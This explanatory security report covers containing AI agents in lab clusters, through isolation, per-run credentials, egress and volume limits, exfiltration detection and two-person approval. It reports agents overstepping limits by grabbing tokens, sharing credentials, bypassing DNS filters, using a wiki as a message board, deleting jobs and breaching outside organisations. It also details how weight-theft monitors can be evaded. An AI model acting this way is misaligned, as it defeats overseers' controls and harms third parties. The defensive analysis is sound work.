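Engineers can run a separate copy of a shared service for each zone. This stops information from moving through the service between zones, but not between agents in the same zone. OpenAI's timeline records agents coordinating on a second copy of the repository software on 17 June. To isolate runs from each other, a laboratory would have to give each run its own copy or remove the agents' permission to write to it.

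A read-only mirror removes that permission. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents should send package requests to people or agents outside the sandbox, who would put the packages in a read-only location. Somebody has to decide which packages to add, because if the mirror fetches missing packages automatically, an agent's request can still cause traffic outside the zone.

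Keirstead also recommended a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data through in one direction only. A diode pointing into a sandbox zone could let packages and tasks in while letting nothing out. The laboratory would then need a second path to get evaluation results out, and that path would carry whatever the agents write. Diodes therefore suit sending packages in and copying logs out to a store that the zone cannot alter, but not services that have to respond to requests.

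### OpenAI's isolation after the incident

On 20 July, OpenAI ordered every workload in its research container service to run in a microVM and at first denied them outbound network access. It also blocked access to the package repository, which it later removed from that environment. The order suggests that some research workloads were still running without microVMs, although Bhardwaj had presented them as OpenAI's approach less than three weeks earlier.

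Under the longer-term plan in OpenAI's report, high-risk or untrusted model code must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the cluster's wider infrastructure. As part of the plan, OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these sandboxes can still use.

The events of 9 July support adding a second network layer, because OpenAI's outbound controls still worked after an agent had taken over the machine around its sandbox. But a second layer alone would have left the route through the repository open. Of the three parts of the plan, the work on services deals most directly with what went wrong.

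The two network layers are not independent if one administrator credential controls both, because an agent that steals it can defeat both. Preventing this is part of protecting the management plane. The July order covered every workload in the container service, but the plan mentions only high-risk or untrusted code. The message board began with agents working on a spreadsheet and a protein database, tasks that few people would have labelled high-risk. The plan would have covered those agents only if OpenAI had counted their code as untrusted.

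OpenAI's own report is the main public evidence for the new design, and it describes several of the changes as still in progress. Bhardwaj's talk is a reason to be careful with such descriptions. He described the dangers accurately and chose a sound sandbox, but its design did not cover the repository.

### What separation costs

Fixed zones leave hardware idle when demand varies. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 accelerators and its customers need 6,000 of them for twelve hours during the day and 3,000 for the twelve hours overnight. In a single pool, researchers can use the spare 3,000 at night. If the laboratory permanently assigns 6,000 to the inference zone, those 3,000 sit idle every night, which wastes 15% of the cluster's daily capacity. The laboratory could move machines between zones every evening, but it would have to clear and restart them each time. Guo and colleagues note that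 such cleaning has to be balanced against keeping the machines busy.

Duplicating services costs more in staff time than in hardware. Engineers have to update every copy of a repository or log collector, and each copy is another chance to get a setting wrong. The software that creates virtual zones also adds interfaces that an intruder can attack.

These restrictions slow researchers down. Under Keirstead's scheme, an agent that needs a missing library overnight may have to wait until somebody approves the library. A laboratory can shorten the wait by stocking the mirror with thousands of common packages in advance, but unusual ones will still cause delays. Guo and colleagues observe that supercomputer users may value security only as long as it doesn't slow them down much. They advise operators to measure how much each security tool slows the system and to include security requirements in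 the first design.

Partitions around training jobs need almost no extra hardware, because software can redraw them whenever a job starts and any accelerator can join any job. Separate machines for sandboxes are also fairly cheap, since most of the code that agents write runs on ordinary processors and the model itself runs elsewhere. They cost more when agents train their own models in experiments and need accelerators inside the sandbox. Permanently separate pools of accelerators for training and inference are the most expensive option, and they add little protection against an agent whose sandbox cannot reach either pool.

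## Credentials for AI agents

Network zones determine which services an agent can contact, and its credentials determine what it can do there. For instance, two sandboxes may both connect to the job scheduler, but one holds a credential that can only list jobs while the other's can delete them. A credential can also make a boundary irrelevant, as the tokens on one machine's disk apparently did at OpenAI on 19 July.

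### Inherited, shared and per-run credentials

The easiest way to give an agent credentials is to run it under the account of the employee who started it, because nobody has to configure anything. But the agent then gets every permission the employee uses in a year, when one task needs a small fraction of them. Services also record the agent's actions under the employee's name, which makes it hard for investigators to distinguish them from the employee's own.

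A workstation often holds saved tokens for several services, and an agent trying to finish its task may use any it finds. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as saying it observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during internal pilot use.

Agent programs commonly ask the user before taking a risky step, but users approve most requests. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic is concerned that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows.

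Alternatively, engineers can create one service account and give its credential to a group of agents. This keeps employees' personal permissions out of the sandbox. However, the account needs every permission that any agent in the group needs, so each agent gets all of them. OpenAI's shared repository credential had this weakness. Sharing a credential also means that the service logs thousands of runs under one name, and responders cannot cut off one misbehaving agent without stopping the rest.

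RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving each application a unique token with the minimum necessary privileges. However, a laboratory may run thousands of copies of one agent application at once, and under a literal reading they would all share a token. A laboratory can go further and give each run its own identity that lasts only as long as the run.

| Arrangement | What a stolen credential opens | What the service's log shows | What stops if responders revoke it |
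|---|---|---|---|
| The agent inherits its user's permissions | Everything the employee can use | The employee's name | The employee's own work and all of that person's agents |
| Agents share a service credential | Everything that any agent in the group needs | The name of the service account | Every agent in the group |
| Each run has its own identity | What that run needs, until the token expires | The run and the person who started it | That run |

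### How a run gets a token

Security engineers call a program running on a cluster a workload. A workload identity system is a credential system that recognises programs by what they are and where they run. Such a system can be built on SPIFFE, an open standard. When a researcher asks an agent to rerun last night's evaluation, the process could work as follows.

1. The management plane records a new run, with the researcher's name, the type of task and the permissions that go with it. It then starts a sandbox on one of its machines.
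2. The platform attests the workload, which means that it establishes which program is asking for a credential. An identity service first checks the physical machine. Software on that machine, outside the sandbox, then reports which container made the request, which image it started from and which run it belongs to.
3. The identity service issues a signed token. It names the run, the researcher, the service that should accept it, the permitted resources and actions, and an expiry time. This one might allow the run to read one evaluation dataset for the next 15 minutes.
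4. The agent presents the token to the storage service. The service verifies the signature, the expiry time and its own name on the token, then compares the request with the permissions. It returns the evaluation dataset and refuses a request for any other.
5. The token expires. If the run is still active, the platform attests the sandbox again and issues a new token. Once the run has ended, it refuses.

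An agent cannot obtain another run's token by claiming to be that run, because the evidence in step 2 comes from outside the sandbox. But an agent that takes over the physical machine can impersonate every workload on it. The identity service can limit the damage by issuing a machine only the identities of runs that the scheduler has placed on it. These protections also depend on keeping the signing key secret.

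Like other identity checks, attestation does not invalidate an agent's token if the agent decides halfway through a task to look for the answer key.

Agents can also copy credentials and share them. Many tokens work for whoever presents them, and OpenAI's agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on a message board for others to use. A service can prevent an agent from using a copied token alone by requiring the caller to prove possession of a private key that belongs to one sandbox. The original agent can still make requests for other agents, so a laboratory also has to restrict communication between agents.

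### Delegation and sub-agents

When an agent works for a person, it should have only those of the person's permissions that the task requires.

Suppose a researcher may read datasets A, B and C and start jobs on up to 64 accelerators, and gives an agent a task that requires datasets A and D and 8 accelerators. The agent should get dataset A and 8 accelerators. It shouldn't get B or C, because the task doesn't need them, or D, because the researcher may not read it. If the identity service granted access based only on the task, anyone could read dataset D by asking an agent to do it. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more rights than its caller uses them on the caller's behalf.

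A sub-agent should receive no more access than its parent has, and usually less. If the parent hands down its own token, the child gets all of the parent's access, and the two agents' actions look the same in the log. Requesting a new token from the identity service is safer. The new token covers only the rights that the parent has and the subtask needs, and it expires no later than the parent's. The service then has a record of which agents descend from which, so responders can have it stop issuing tokens to a parent and all its descendants together.

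An agent can easily evade the rule if it can start an ordinary new job in the researcher's name. The scheduler would treat the job as a request from a person and give it the researcher's rights again. Any job that an agent starts must therefore carry a record of its parent.

Agents with narrow tokens can also gain broad access by cooperating. If ten sub-agents can each read a different dataset and can exchange messages, the group can read all ten. The blast radius of cooperating agents is at least the union of their permissions. A laboratory concerned about groups of agents needs limits for the task as a whole, including the number of sub-agents and the total computing power.

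### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

In section 5.2.5 of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on the cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's automated offline monitoring, which reviews agents' activity afterward, did not cover the main agent or its sub-agents. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs, and people discovered the agents only because of the deletion.

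Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the site yage.ai, likewise attributes the uncertainty about intent to missing logs.

The skipped permission checks were part of the agent program, while the jobs belonged to the cluster. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the cluster accepted the sub-agent's request to delete jobs that were not its own, a permission its task probably did not require. If the sub-agent's token had covered only the jobs its own run had created, the cluster would have rejected the request whether it was mistaken or deliberate, so no one would have needed to know what the agent intended.

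Anthropic has since added blocking controls that, according to ai.rud.is, would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that its offline monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on clusters with very sensitive resources.

Coverage was also uneven among the agents that Anthropic did monitor. ai.rud.is reports that one monitor read every extended-thinking response from common agent programs. Another examined 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools.

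Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a late-August post, reports that the company had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. An identity service could help enforce such controls by issuing tokens only to runs whose activity the laboratory is recording. An employee could still start an unlogged agent, but it could not do anything on the sensitive cluster that required a token.

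### Brokers

According to a post on containment by Anthropic's engineers, credentials that never enter an agent's sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause would have been a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

A broker is a program outside the sandbox that holds the secret and makes calls for the agent. Suppose an outside company sells access to a dataset and offers customers only a permanent key. The agent asks the broker for the dataset and identifies itself with its run token. The broker checks that this run may download the dataset, calls the company with the key and returns only the data. The run token works only with the broker, so it would be of little use to anyone who copied it elsewhere.

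The design works best when the broker offers a few specific operations, such as downloading a named dataset. If the broker forwards any request to any address, an agent that never sees the key can still do most of what the key allows. OpenAI's package repository made outside requests for agents in this way, although it was not built as a general broker.

Brokers also collect valuable secrets in one place. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies that worked for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a credential for calling models. ai.rud.is reports that the key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. The platform was much like a broker, since it held a key its users were not supposed to have. Anthropic found no access to weights or customer data. A laboratory can reduce this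 risk by running separate brokers for separate services, so that a flaw in one exposes only the secrets it holds.

### How long access lasts after revocation

Anthropic contained the contractors' access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but most of the exposure came before anyone knew. Short-lived tokens help limit exposure after discovery, and how much they help depends on how services check them.

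Suppose responders decide at 14:00 that a group of agents is misbehaving, and the identity service immediately stops issuing them tokens. The services the agents use check only a token's signature and expiry time, so an agent that renewed a 12-hour token just before 14:00 can keep using it until almost 02:00. With a 15-minute token, it would lose access by 14:15.

If 1,000 agents renewed their 12-hour tokens at evenly spread times and renewals stopped at 14:00, 750 agents would still have access at 17:00 and 500 at 20:00. A 12-hour token could last through nearly all of an escalation like the one at Hugging Face, which took under 13 hours.

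The shorter lifetime adds relatively little computing load. If 10,000 agents renew every 15 minutes, the identity service handles 40,000 requests an hour, or about 11 a second. The bigger drawback is that if the service fails, every agent on the cluster loses access within 15 minutes, including those doing urgent work.

Services can also reject a revoked token before it expires, either by checking each request with the identity service or by keeping a list of revoked tokens. Kubernetes, for example, can tie a token to a group of containers. A service that checks the token with Kubernetes rejects it once the group no longer exists, while a service that checks only the signature accepts it until it expires. A laboratory could require the live check for dangerous actions, such as deleting jobs or changing permissions, and accept a short delay in revocation for the rest.

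These measures don't help until someone decides to act. Between OpenAI's alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the evaluation, an agent with a 15-minute token could have renewed it 22 times. Expiry also doesn't close a connection that the service checked only at the start, stop a job that is already running, or revoke another credential that the agent created while it had access. Responders have to find and remove those separately.

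Anthropic requires privileged cloud identities to reauthenticate every hour. ai.rud.is lists this among ten controls that protect model weights. It adds that the public report redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the hourly rule has exceptions.

### Tasks that nobody can define in advance

Researchers may object that this assumes the laboratory knows in advance what a task will require. An agent investigating why a training run became unstable might need the logs, then an old checkpoint, then a dataset nobody expected it to need. If the laboratory grants too little access, the agent gets stuck, and granting enough to prevent that means returning to broad permissions.

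As the objection says, a laboratory cannot predict every permission an agent will need, but least privilege does not require it to. A run can start with a narrow, standard set of permissions for its type of task, and the agent can request more when a service denies it access. The request would include the resource, the action, the reason and the time needed. Any added permissions would apply only to that run and expire automatically, so the next run would start with the standard set.

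Laboratories already apply a version of this to people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) includes a security plan from October 2024 that would give employees only temporary access to model weights, with the smallest necessary set of permissions. An employee would have to justify the request, confirm it with a hardware device and obtain approval. The company called these plans non-binding and said many of the measures were already in place.

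Agents make far more requests than employees do, so a person cannot examine each one. Suppose a laboratory starts 5,000 runs a day and one in ten requests an extension, which makes 500 requests. If fixed rules can settle 95% of these, such as requests for read access to a dataset that the researcher's team already owns, people have to examine 25. If people had to judge all 500, they would probably approve them as readily as Claude Code users approved prompts.

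Some researchers have tried letting a language model set an agent's limits. *Progent* (2025) presents software that checks every tool call an agent makes against a policy. A developer wraps the agent's tools so that calls pass through the checker, and adds some general rules. A language model can then write further rules for the user's particular request. The rules can allow or forbid a tool depending on the details of the call, and specify what happens after a refusal. As the agent works, a model judges whether the result of a tool call might require changing the rules, and updates them if so.

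This is close to starting with narrow permissions and extending them on demand, with no person involved. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews the system, says the main danger is that hostile instructions in a tool result may lead the update step to loosen the limits. In a laboratory, such instructions could come from another agent through a shared file or message board. The review adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand even with Progent's checking tools, and that the system does nothing about harmful text in the agent's answers.

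Where the check happens also matters for a rogue deployment. A wrapper around the agent's tools covers only calls made through those tools. An agent that can write and run its own code may contact a service directly, leaving only the service's own check of the token. Progent's rules could still help decide what to put in the token. To keep hostile text from widening the token's permissions, the identity service could let a model propose extensions but automatically grant only those on a fixed list that neither the agent nor that model can edit.

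Some tasks still need dangerous permissions. An agent that repairs the job scheduler, for example, may need access that would also let it break the scheduler. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. The laboratory can at least separate diagnosis from repair. The agent investigates with a read-only token and proposes a specific change. Once a person approves the change, the agent gets a second token that permits only that change and expires after a few minutes.

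## Limits on outbound traffic

A narrow token restricts what an agent can do inside the cluster, but not where the agent's machine can send data. Laboratories use egress limits for that. These limits are meant to keep model weights from leaving, stop agents from acting on other people's systems (as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face), and cut agents off from outside help, such as hacking tools, instructions or another company's AI model.

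The weights of a large model can fill terabytes, while a command that deletes a database may fit in a hundred bytes. A limit on outbound traffic that makes stealing the weights impractical may therefore do nothing to stop the command.

### Destinations, proxies and name lookups

A destination allowlist is the basic control. A firewall at the edge of the zone drops any connection to a destination that isn't on the list. This makes most of the internet unreachable, which protects outside systems and keeps out most outside tools. The control is weaker when many people share a permitted destination. For example, if the list includes a public code-hosting site, an agent may be able to reach every account on it, including accounts that accept uploads.

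A proxy can be more selective, because it makes web requests on the agents' behalf and can examine each one. A caching proxy also stores copies of pages and packages. If an agent requests something already stored, nothing leaves the cluster. If the proxy has to fetch a page live, the agent's request reaches an outside server, and an ordinary request is enough to change the content of some websites.

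Engineers can find it hard to let agents read from the internet while preventing them from writing to it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes OpenAI agents whose environment was supposed to allow only reading. Starting in May, agents working on timed web searches used a German-language programming wiki as a message board and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages.

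Name lookups need their own control. Before a program connects to a named site, it looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). A cluster's lookup server normally forwards names it can't resolve to servers elsewhere on the internet, so a lookup can send a small message out of the cluster even if the firewall blocks the connection that follows. A lookup server that resolves only names on the allowlist and forwards no others is safer. The firewall still has to check destinations, because a program that already has a numeric address doesn't need a lookup.

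A volume limit caps the amount of data that can leave in a given time, wherever it is going.

| Control | Keeping weights in | Protecting outside systems | Cutting off outside tools and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination allowlist | Helps, unless a permitted destination accepts uploads | Main control | Main control |
| Caching proxy | Helps if it serves only stored copies | Strong with stored copies, weaker with live fetching | Restricts agents to what the proxy will supply |
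| Control of name lookups | Closes a slow leak | Supports the allowlist | Supports the allowlist |
| Volume limit | Main control | Very little effect | Very little effect |

### How long the weights would take to leave

A volume limit works for weights because they are so large. If an intruder can use the whole allowance, the theft takes:

time = weight size / (compression factor × permitted rate)

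If the weights fill 2 TB, an intruder with a 10 Gbit/s connection, which carries 1.25 GB a second, could copy them out uncompressed in about 27 minutes. An alert alone may come too late at that speed. OpenAI aims for the systems that monitor its models' reasoning to notify staff within 30 minutes of surfacing a concern, and a network alert that took 30 minutes would arrive after the copy was complete. With a limit of 1 GB a day, the same copy would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. Compressing the weights tenfold would reduce that to 200 days.

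The permitted rate has to be a total for the whole cluster. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers a theft spread over 10,000 servers, each of which leaks one ten-thousandth of the weights. If every server had its own allowance of 1 GB a day, together they could send 10 TB a day, enough to leak the 2 TB of weights in under five hours.

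A laboratory can set the rate of outbound traffic but has little influence over how far a thief compresses the weights. Engineers who compress a model for everyday use need it to stay fast, so they usually stop at about fourfold. A thief can go further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it later with more training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

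The larger Qwen2-7B lost much more, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter (roughly tenfold compression), but the researchers had given it only a twentieth as much retraining. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might withstand 160-fold compression. They based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not run full evaluations of the model's abilities.

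Tenfold compression is therefore a reasonable planning assumption but not a safe upper limit. If a laboratory already stores its weights at 4 bits per parameter, a thief can compress them less. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They had more success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. The mark can help investigators after a theft, but it doesn't slow the theft, and the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal.

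### Why inference servers are harder

A training zone can manage with a small allowance most of the time, because it rarely has to send out anything large. Inference servers have to send data out continuously. Suppose a laboratory's servers produce a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at 4 bytes each. That is about 346 GB a day. If all of this output carried hidden data, 2 TB of weights could leave in about 6 days. If 1% of it did, the theft would take about 580 days. Compressing the weights tenfold would cut these times to about 14 hours and 58 days. A volume limit set just above normal traffic would not prevent any of these thefts.

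Brown and colleagues modelled such a theft for a system the size of GPT-4. They assumed that the thief controlled 200,000 accounts, that each account produced ten pages of text per day, and that a tenth of the output was hidden data. An uncompressed copy would then take 6,000 days, and one compressed 32-fold would take 188. Assuming a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83%. The model does not account for a busier thief being easier to notice, so these percentages are mainly useful for showing how much depends on compression. With one generated image per account per day, the compressed copy would take under four days.

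A laboratory can also compress its outbound traffic and lower its upload limit accordingly. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) proposes splitting the service between an inner data centre that holds the valuable model and an outer one that serves customers and holds a weaker model the laboratory could tolerate losing. Both centres run the weaker model, so the inner one has to send only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions. The paper's optimistic estimate is 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a million tokens a second would require about 1.1 GB of uploads a day, and a thief who controlled all of that traffic would need about 1,850 days to remove 2 TB.

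The proposal also calls for outgoing cables that physically cannot exceed a set data rate, in case the monitoring software fails. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in a zone next to the inner centre, so that their traffic would not count against the outer limit. That zone would need its own upload limit, because an agent working there could collect weights hidden in the model's output. The author guessed that the approach had a 25% chance of making theft over the network impossible at fairly low cost, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

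Later work has not compressed ordinary answers as far as 0.1 bits per token. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers more briefly, then compressed the result to about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, the 346 GB would shrink to about 10 GB a day, enough to remove 2 TB of uncompressed weights in about 190 days. They also had a small model, Claude Haiku, ask the much stronger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions, so Opus's answers took only ten bits. With this help, Haiku solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but a larger model had solved, depending on the benchmark. On several benchmarks, Haiku did about as well when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits often contributed little.

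### Checking outputs for hidden data

A laboratory can check whether the model produced the bytes that leave an inference server, as well as counting them. A model chooses each token at random from a weighted set of candidates. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so the same model, prompt and seed should give the same answer. To hide data in an answer, a compromised server has to choose some tokens differently.

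Rinberg and colleagues (2025) propose a gateway that records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server then reruns a random sample on a trusted copy of the model and compares the tokens. It can check a whole answer in one pass, which takes less compute than generating the answer again. It reports serious differences to the security team.

Uncompromised servers also produce mismatches, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The checker has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can hide data among them. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the output could carry, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. For a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic a day, stealing the model would take more than 200 days instead of one. In the example with a million tokens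 a second, 0.5% is about 1.7 GB a day, so removing 2 TB would take about 1,160 days, or 116 with tenfold compression.

These figures assume that the thief has no other way to get data out, such as varying the timing of messages, and cannot alter the log or predict which answers the server will check. The verification server must also be trustworthy. It needs its own copy of the weights, so the laboratory has one more machine to protect.

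The 2025 paper classifies single tokens as safe, suspicious or dangerous but leaves open how to combine these labels to decide when to raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule flagged nearly every honest stream of answers and missed every stream from a thief who did not know the seed.

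Their replacement combines evidence from many answers by starting with a score of 1 and multiplying it after each answer. Suppose that at most 10% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch. At the method's highest setting, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring continues. The researchers set the alarm at 200 and allowed another 0.5% for errors in measuring the honest mismatch rate, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%.

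In the tests, the new method caught every thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to places where honest servers also tend to disagree. On Qwen3-32B, the method still caught this thief in every trial at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught this thief within 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token.

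At a million tokens a second, a leak of 0.03 bits per token comes to about 330 MB a day, so stealing 2 TB of uncompressed weights would take more than 16 years. A longer test might also catch the thief, unless the leak keeps mismatches within the honest rate. But a 256-bit key could leave in about 8,400 tokens, or some thirty answers of the length that model gave in the tests. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their method does not prevent thefts of such small secrets.

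### Anthropic's bandwidth limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes limits the company has placed on how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block traffic if unusual bandwidth suggests a theft. The company says that introducing the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. A laboratory can't set a low limit until it knows which large transfers are legitimate.

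Anthropic called the controls preliminary and more experimental than its other new security measures, such as requiring a second person to approve access to weights. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal weights before being detected, so they were not yet that low in May 2025. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

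The 2025 security standard that these controls supported covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The definition was written for people, but an internal AI agent with that kind of access would fit it. The standard therefore gives little assurance about the agents best placed to take the weights.

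### Indirect paths and OpenAI's new rules

Allowlists and volume limits can both miss cases where a permitted service fetches or sends something for the agent, as OpenAI's package repository did in July. OpenAI reports that its agents also got public web-testing and screenshot services to make requests for them, so the agents' own connections never showed the final destination.

Under the new rules in OpenAI's August report, workloads in its research clusters can connect only to a tightly controlled set of approved destinations. OpenAI is also restricting alternative routes through shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links. High-risk or untrusted workloads are not allowed any "direct or transitive" internet access. They can use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only for workflows that need it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research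 workloads can use that service, including for live fetching.

Gateways and separate firewalls enforce the rules, and other controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own boundary or opening a new route. Approved connections also pass through systems that look for intrusions, stolen data and unusual traffic volumes. OpenAI wants few or no outbound paths to remain even if an entire cluster is compromised.

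The word "transitive" makes this much stricter than an ordinary allowlist. Suppose a sandbox may contact only a log collector, and the log collector forwards its records to an outside company. The sandbox then has a transitive path out, even though its own firewall blocks all external addresses. To close that path, engineers must either give the collector an egress limit suited to its least trusted user or stop the sandbox from controlling what the collector sends. They must do this for every service the sandbox can reach, directly or through other services.

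On 20 September 2026, less than a month after OpenAI published its rules, an agent in a training run got past another of the company's network controls. It bypassed DNS filtering and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools. Either the new rules did not yet cover that run, or the layers that should have backed up the DNS filter did not stop the query.

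### Small messages

A question to a chatbot is too small for any practical volume limit to stop, and so are most actions that harm outside systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One of the models placed a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. The boundary between the test environment and the internet had failed, and the damage did not require moving anything as large as a set of weights.

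Evaluators sometimes open that boundary deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol open internet access while it tried to break into a simulated network. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions that involved outside services. In one, it used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside network providers. Nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, which the institute considers a possible cause. Clearer instructions might have helped, but an allowlist containing only the simulated network would have blocked those services even if the model misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

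Under a volume limit of 1 GB a day, sending out 2 TB of uncompressed weights would take more than five years. Under the same limit, agents could send a million 1,000-byte commands every day. A limit a thousand times lower would still allow a thousand commands a day, and it would block much of the laboratory's ordinary work. Volume limits therefore protect weights well but hardly hinder small commands. To stop those, a laboratory has to control the destinations its agents can reach, directly or through another service.

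## Approval of privileged actions by more than one person

A command that gives an account administrator rights is short and goes to a service inside the cluster, so limits on outbound traffic don't affect it. Narrow credentials prevent most agents from running it, but some employees and programs need to create administrators as part of their work. For a few actions this dangerous, a laboratory can require approval from several people before the system carries them out. An agent that has taken over one employee's account then still needs another person's approval.

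### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to copy a finished model's weights to a new group of inference servers.

1. The engineer, or an agent working for the engineer, submits a request to an approval service. The request gives the file's hash, the destination, the requester's name, the reason, an expiry time and a serial number that no other request shares.
2. The approval service picks two other people. Each reads the request on a device that the engineer's agents cannot control and confirms it with a hardware security key, which signs a value computed from the full text of the request.
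3. The weight storage service receives the request and both signatures. It checks that they match the request, that they come from two different people entitled to approve this kind of action, and that neither is the engineer. It also checks the expiry time and whether the serial number is new.
4. The service copies that file to that destination and marks the serial number as used. If anyone submits the same approvals again, it refuses.
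5. Both services record the request, the approvers and the result in a log that none of these people can edit.

Hardware-backed passkeys matter because a password or saved login can leak to an agent. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that these passkeys keep the private credential on a physical device, which makes it much harder to phish or copy.

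Laboratories can also approve a period of access instead of a single action, as in Anthropic's plan for temporary access to model weights. In the version in place by May 2025, the requester counts as one of the two parties, so only one other person has to judge the request.

In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues recommend approving a narrow operation where possible, because the second person then knows precisely what they are authorizing. They keep broad approval, such as permission to act in a powerful role, for unusual work that nobody has built a specific tool for.

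### Binding the approval to the action

If two people approve an hour's access to weight storage so that an engineer can copy one model, an agent in the engineer's session can use that hour to copy a different one. An approval that covers only one file and one destination prevents this.

An approver who sees the exact command may still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it examined. It points out that a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A request to run a program should therefore include the program's hash, so that nobody can change the code between approval and execution.

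The target service has to check the approvals itself. If an approval tool collects the signatures and then calls weight storage with its own administrator credential, anyone who steals that credential can copy the weights without approval. The deletion of Anthropic's jobs exposed a similar weakness, because the skipped permission checks were in the agent program rather than the cluster. Barrett and colleagues describe a Google design in which a production service that receives a sensitive command requires a cryptographically signed approval from a separate service. An intruder who controls the target service can still switch off its checks.

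### Rules for k of n people, and split keys

If a laboratory always requires approval from the same two people, it cannot approve a privileged action when either is unreachable. A k-of-n rule makes this less likely by accepting approvals from any k people on a list of n. Suppose each approver independently has an 80% chance of being reachable at night. Two named people are both reachable 64% of the time, but at least two of five are reachable 99.3% of the time, and at least three of five 94.2%.

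A longer list of eligible approvers can weaken a two-person rule if a requester may keep asking until enough people agree. Suppose there are five approvers and each wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests, independently. If a bad request goes to all five, the chance that at least two accept it is about 8.1%. If the system instead picks two approvers and a refusal from either blocks the request, the chance that it is approved is 1%.

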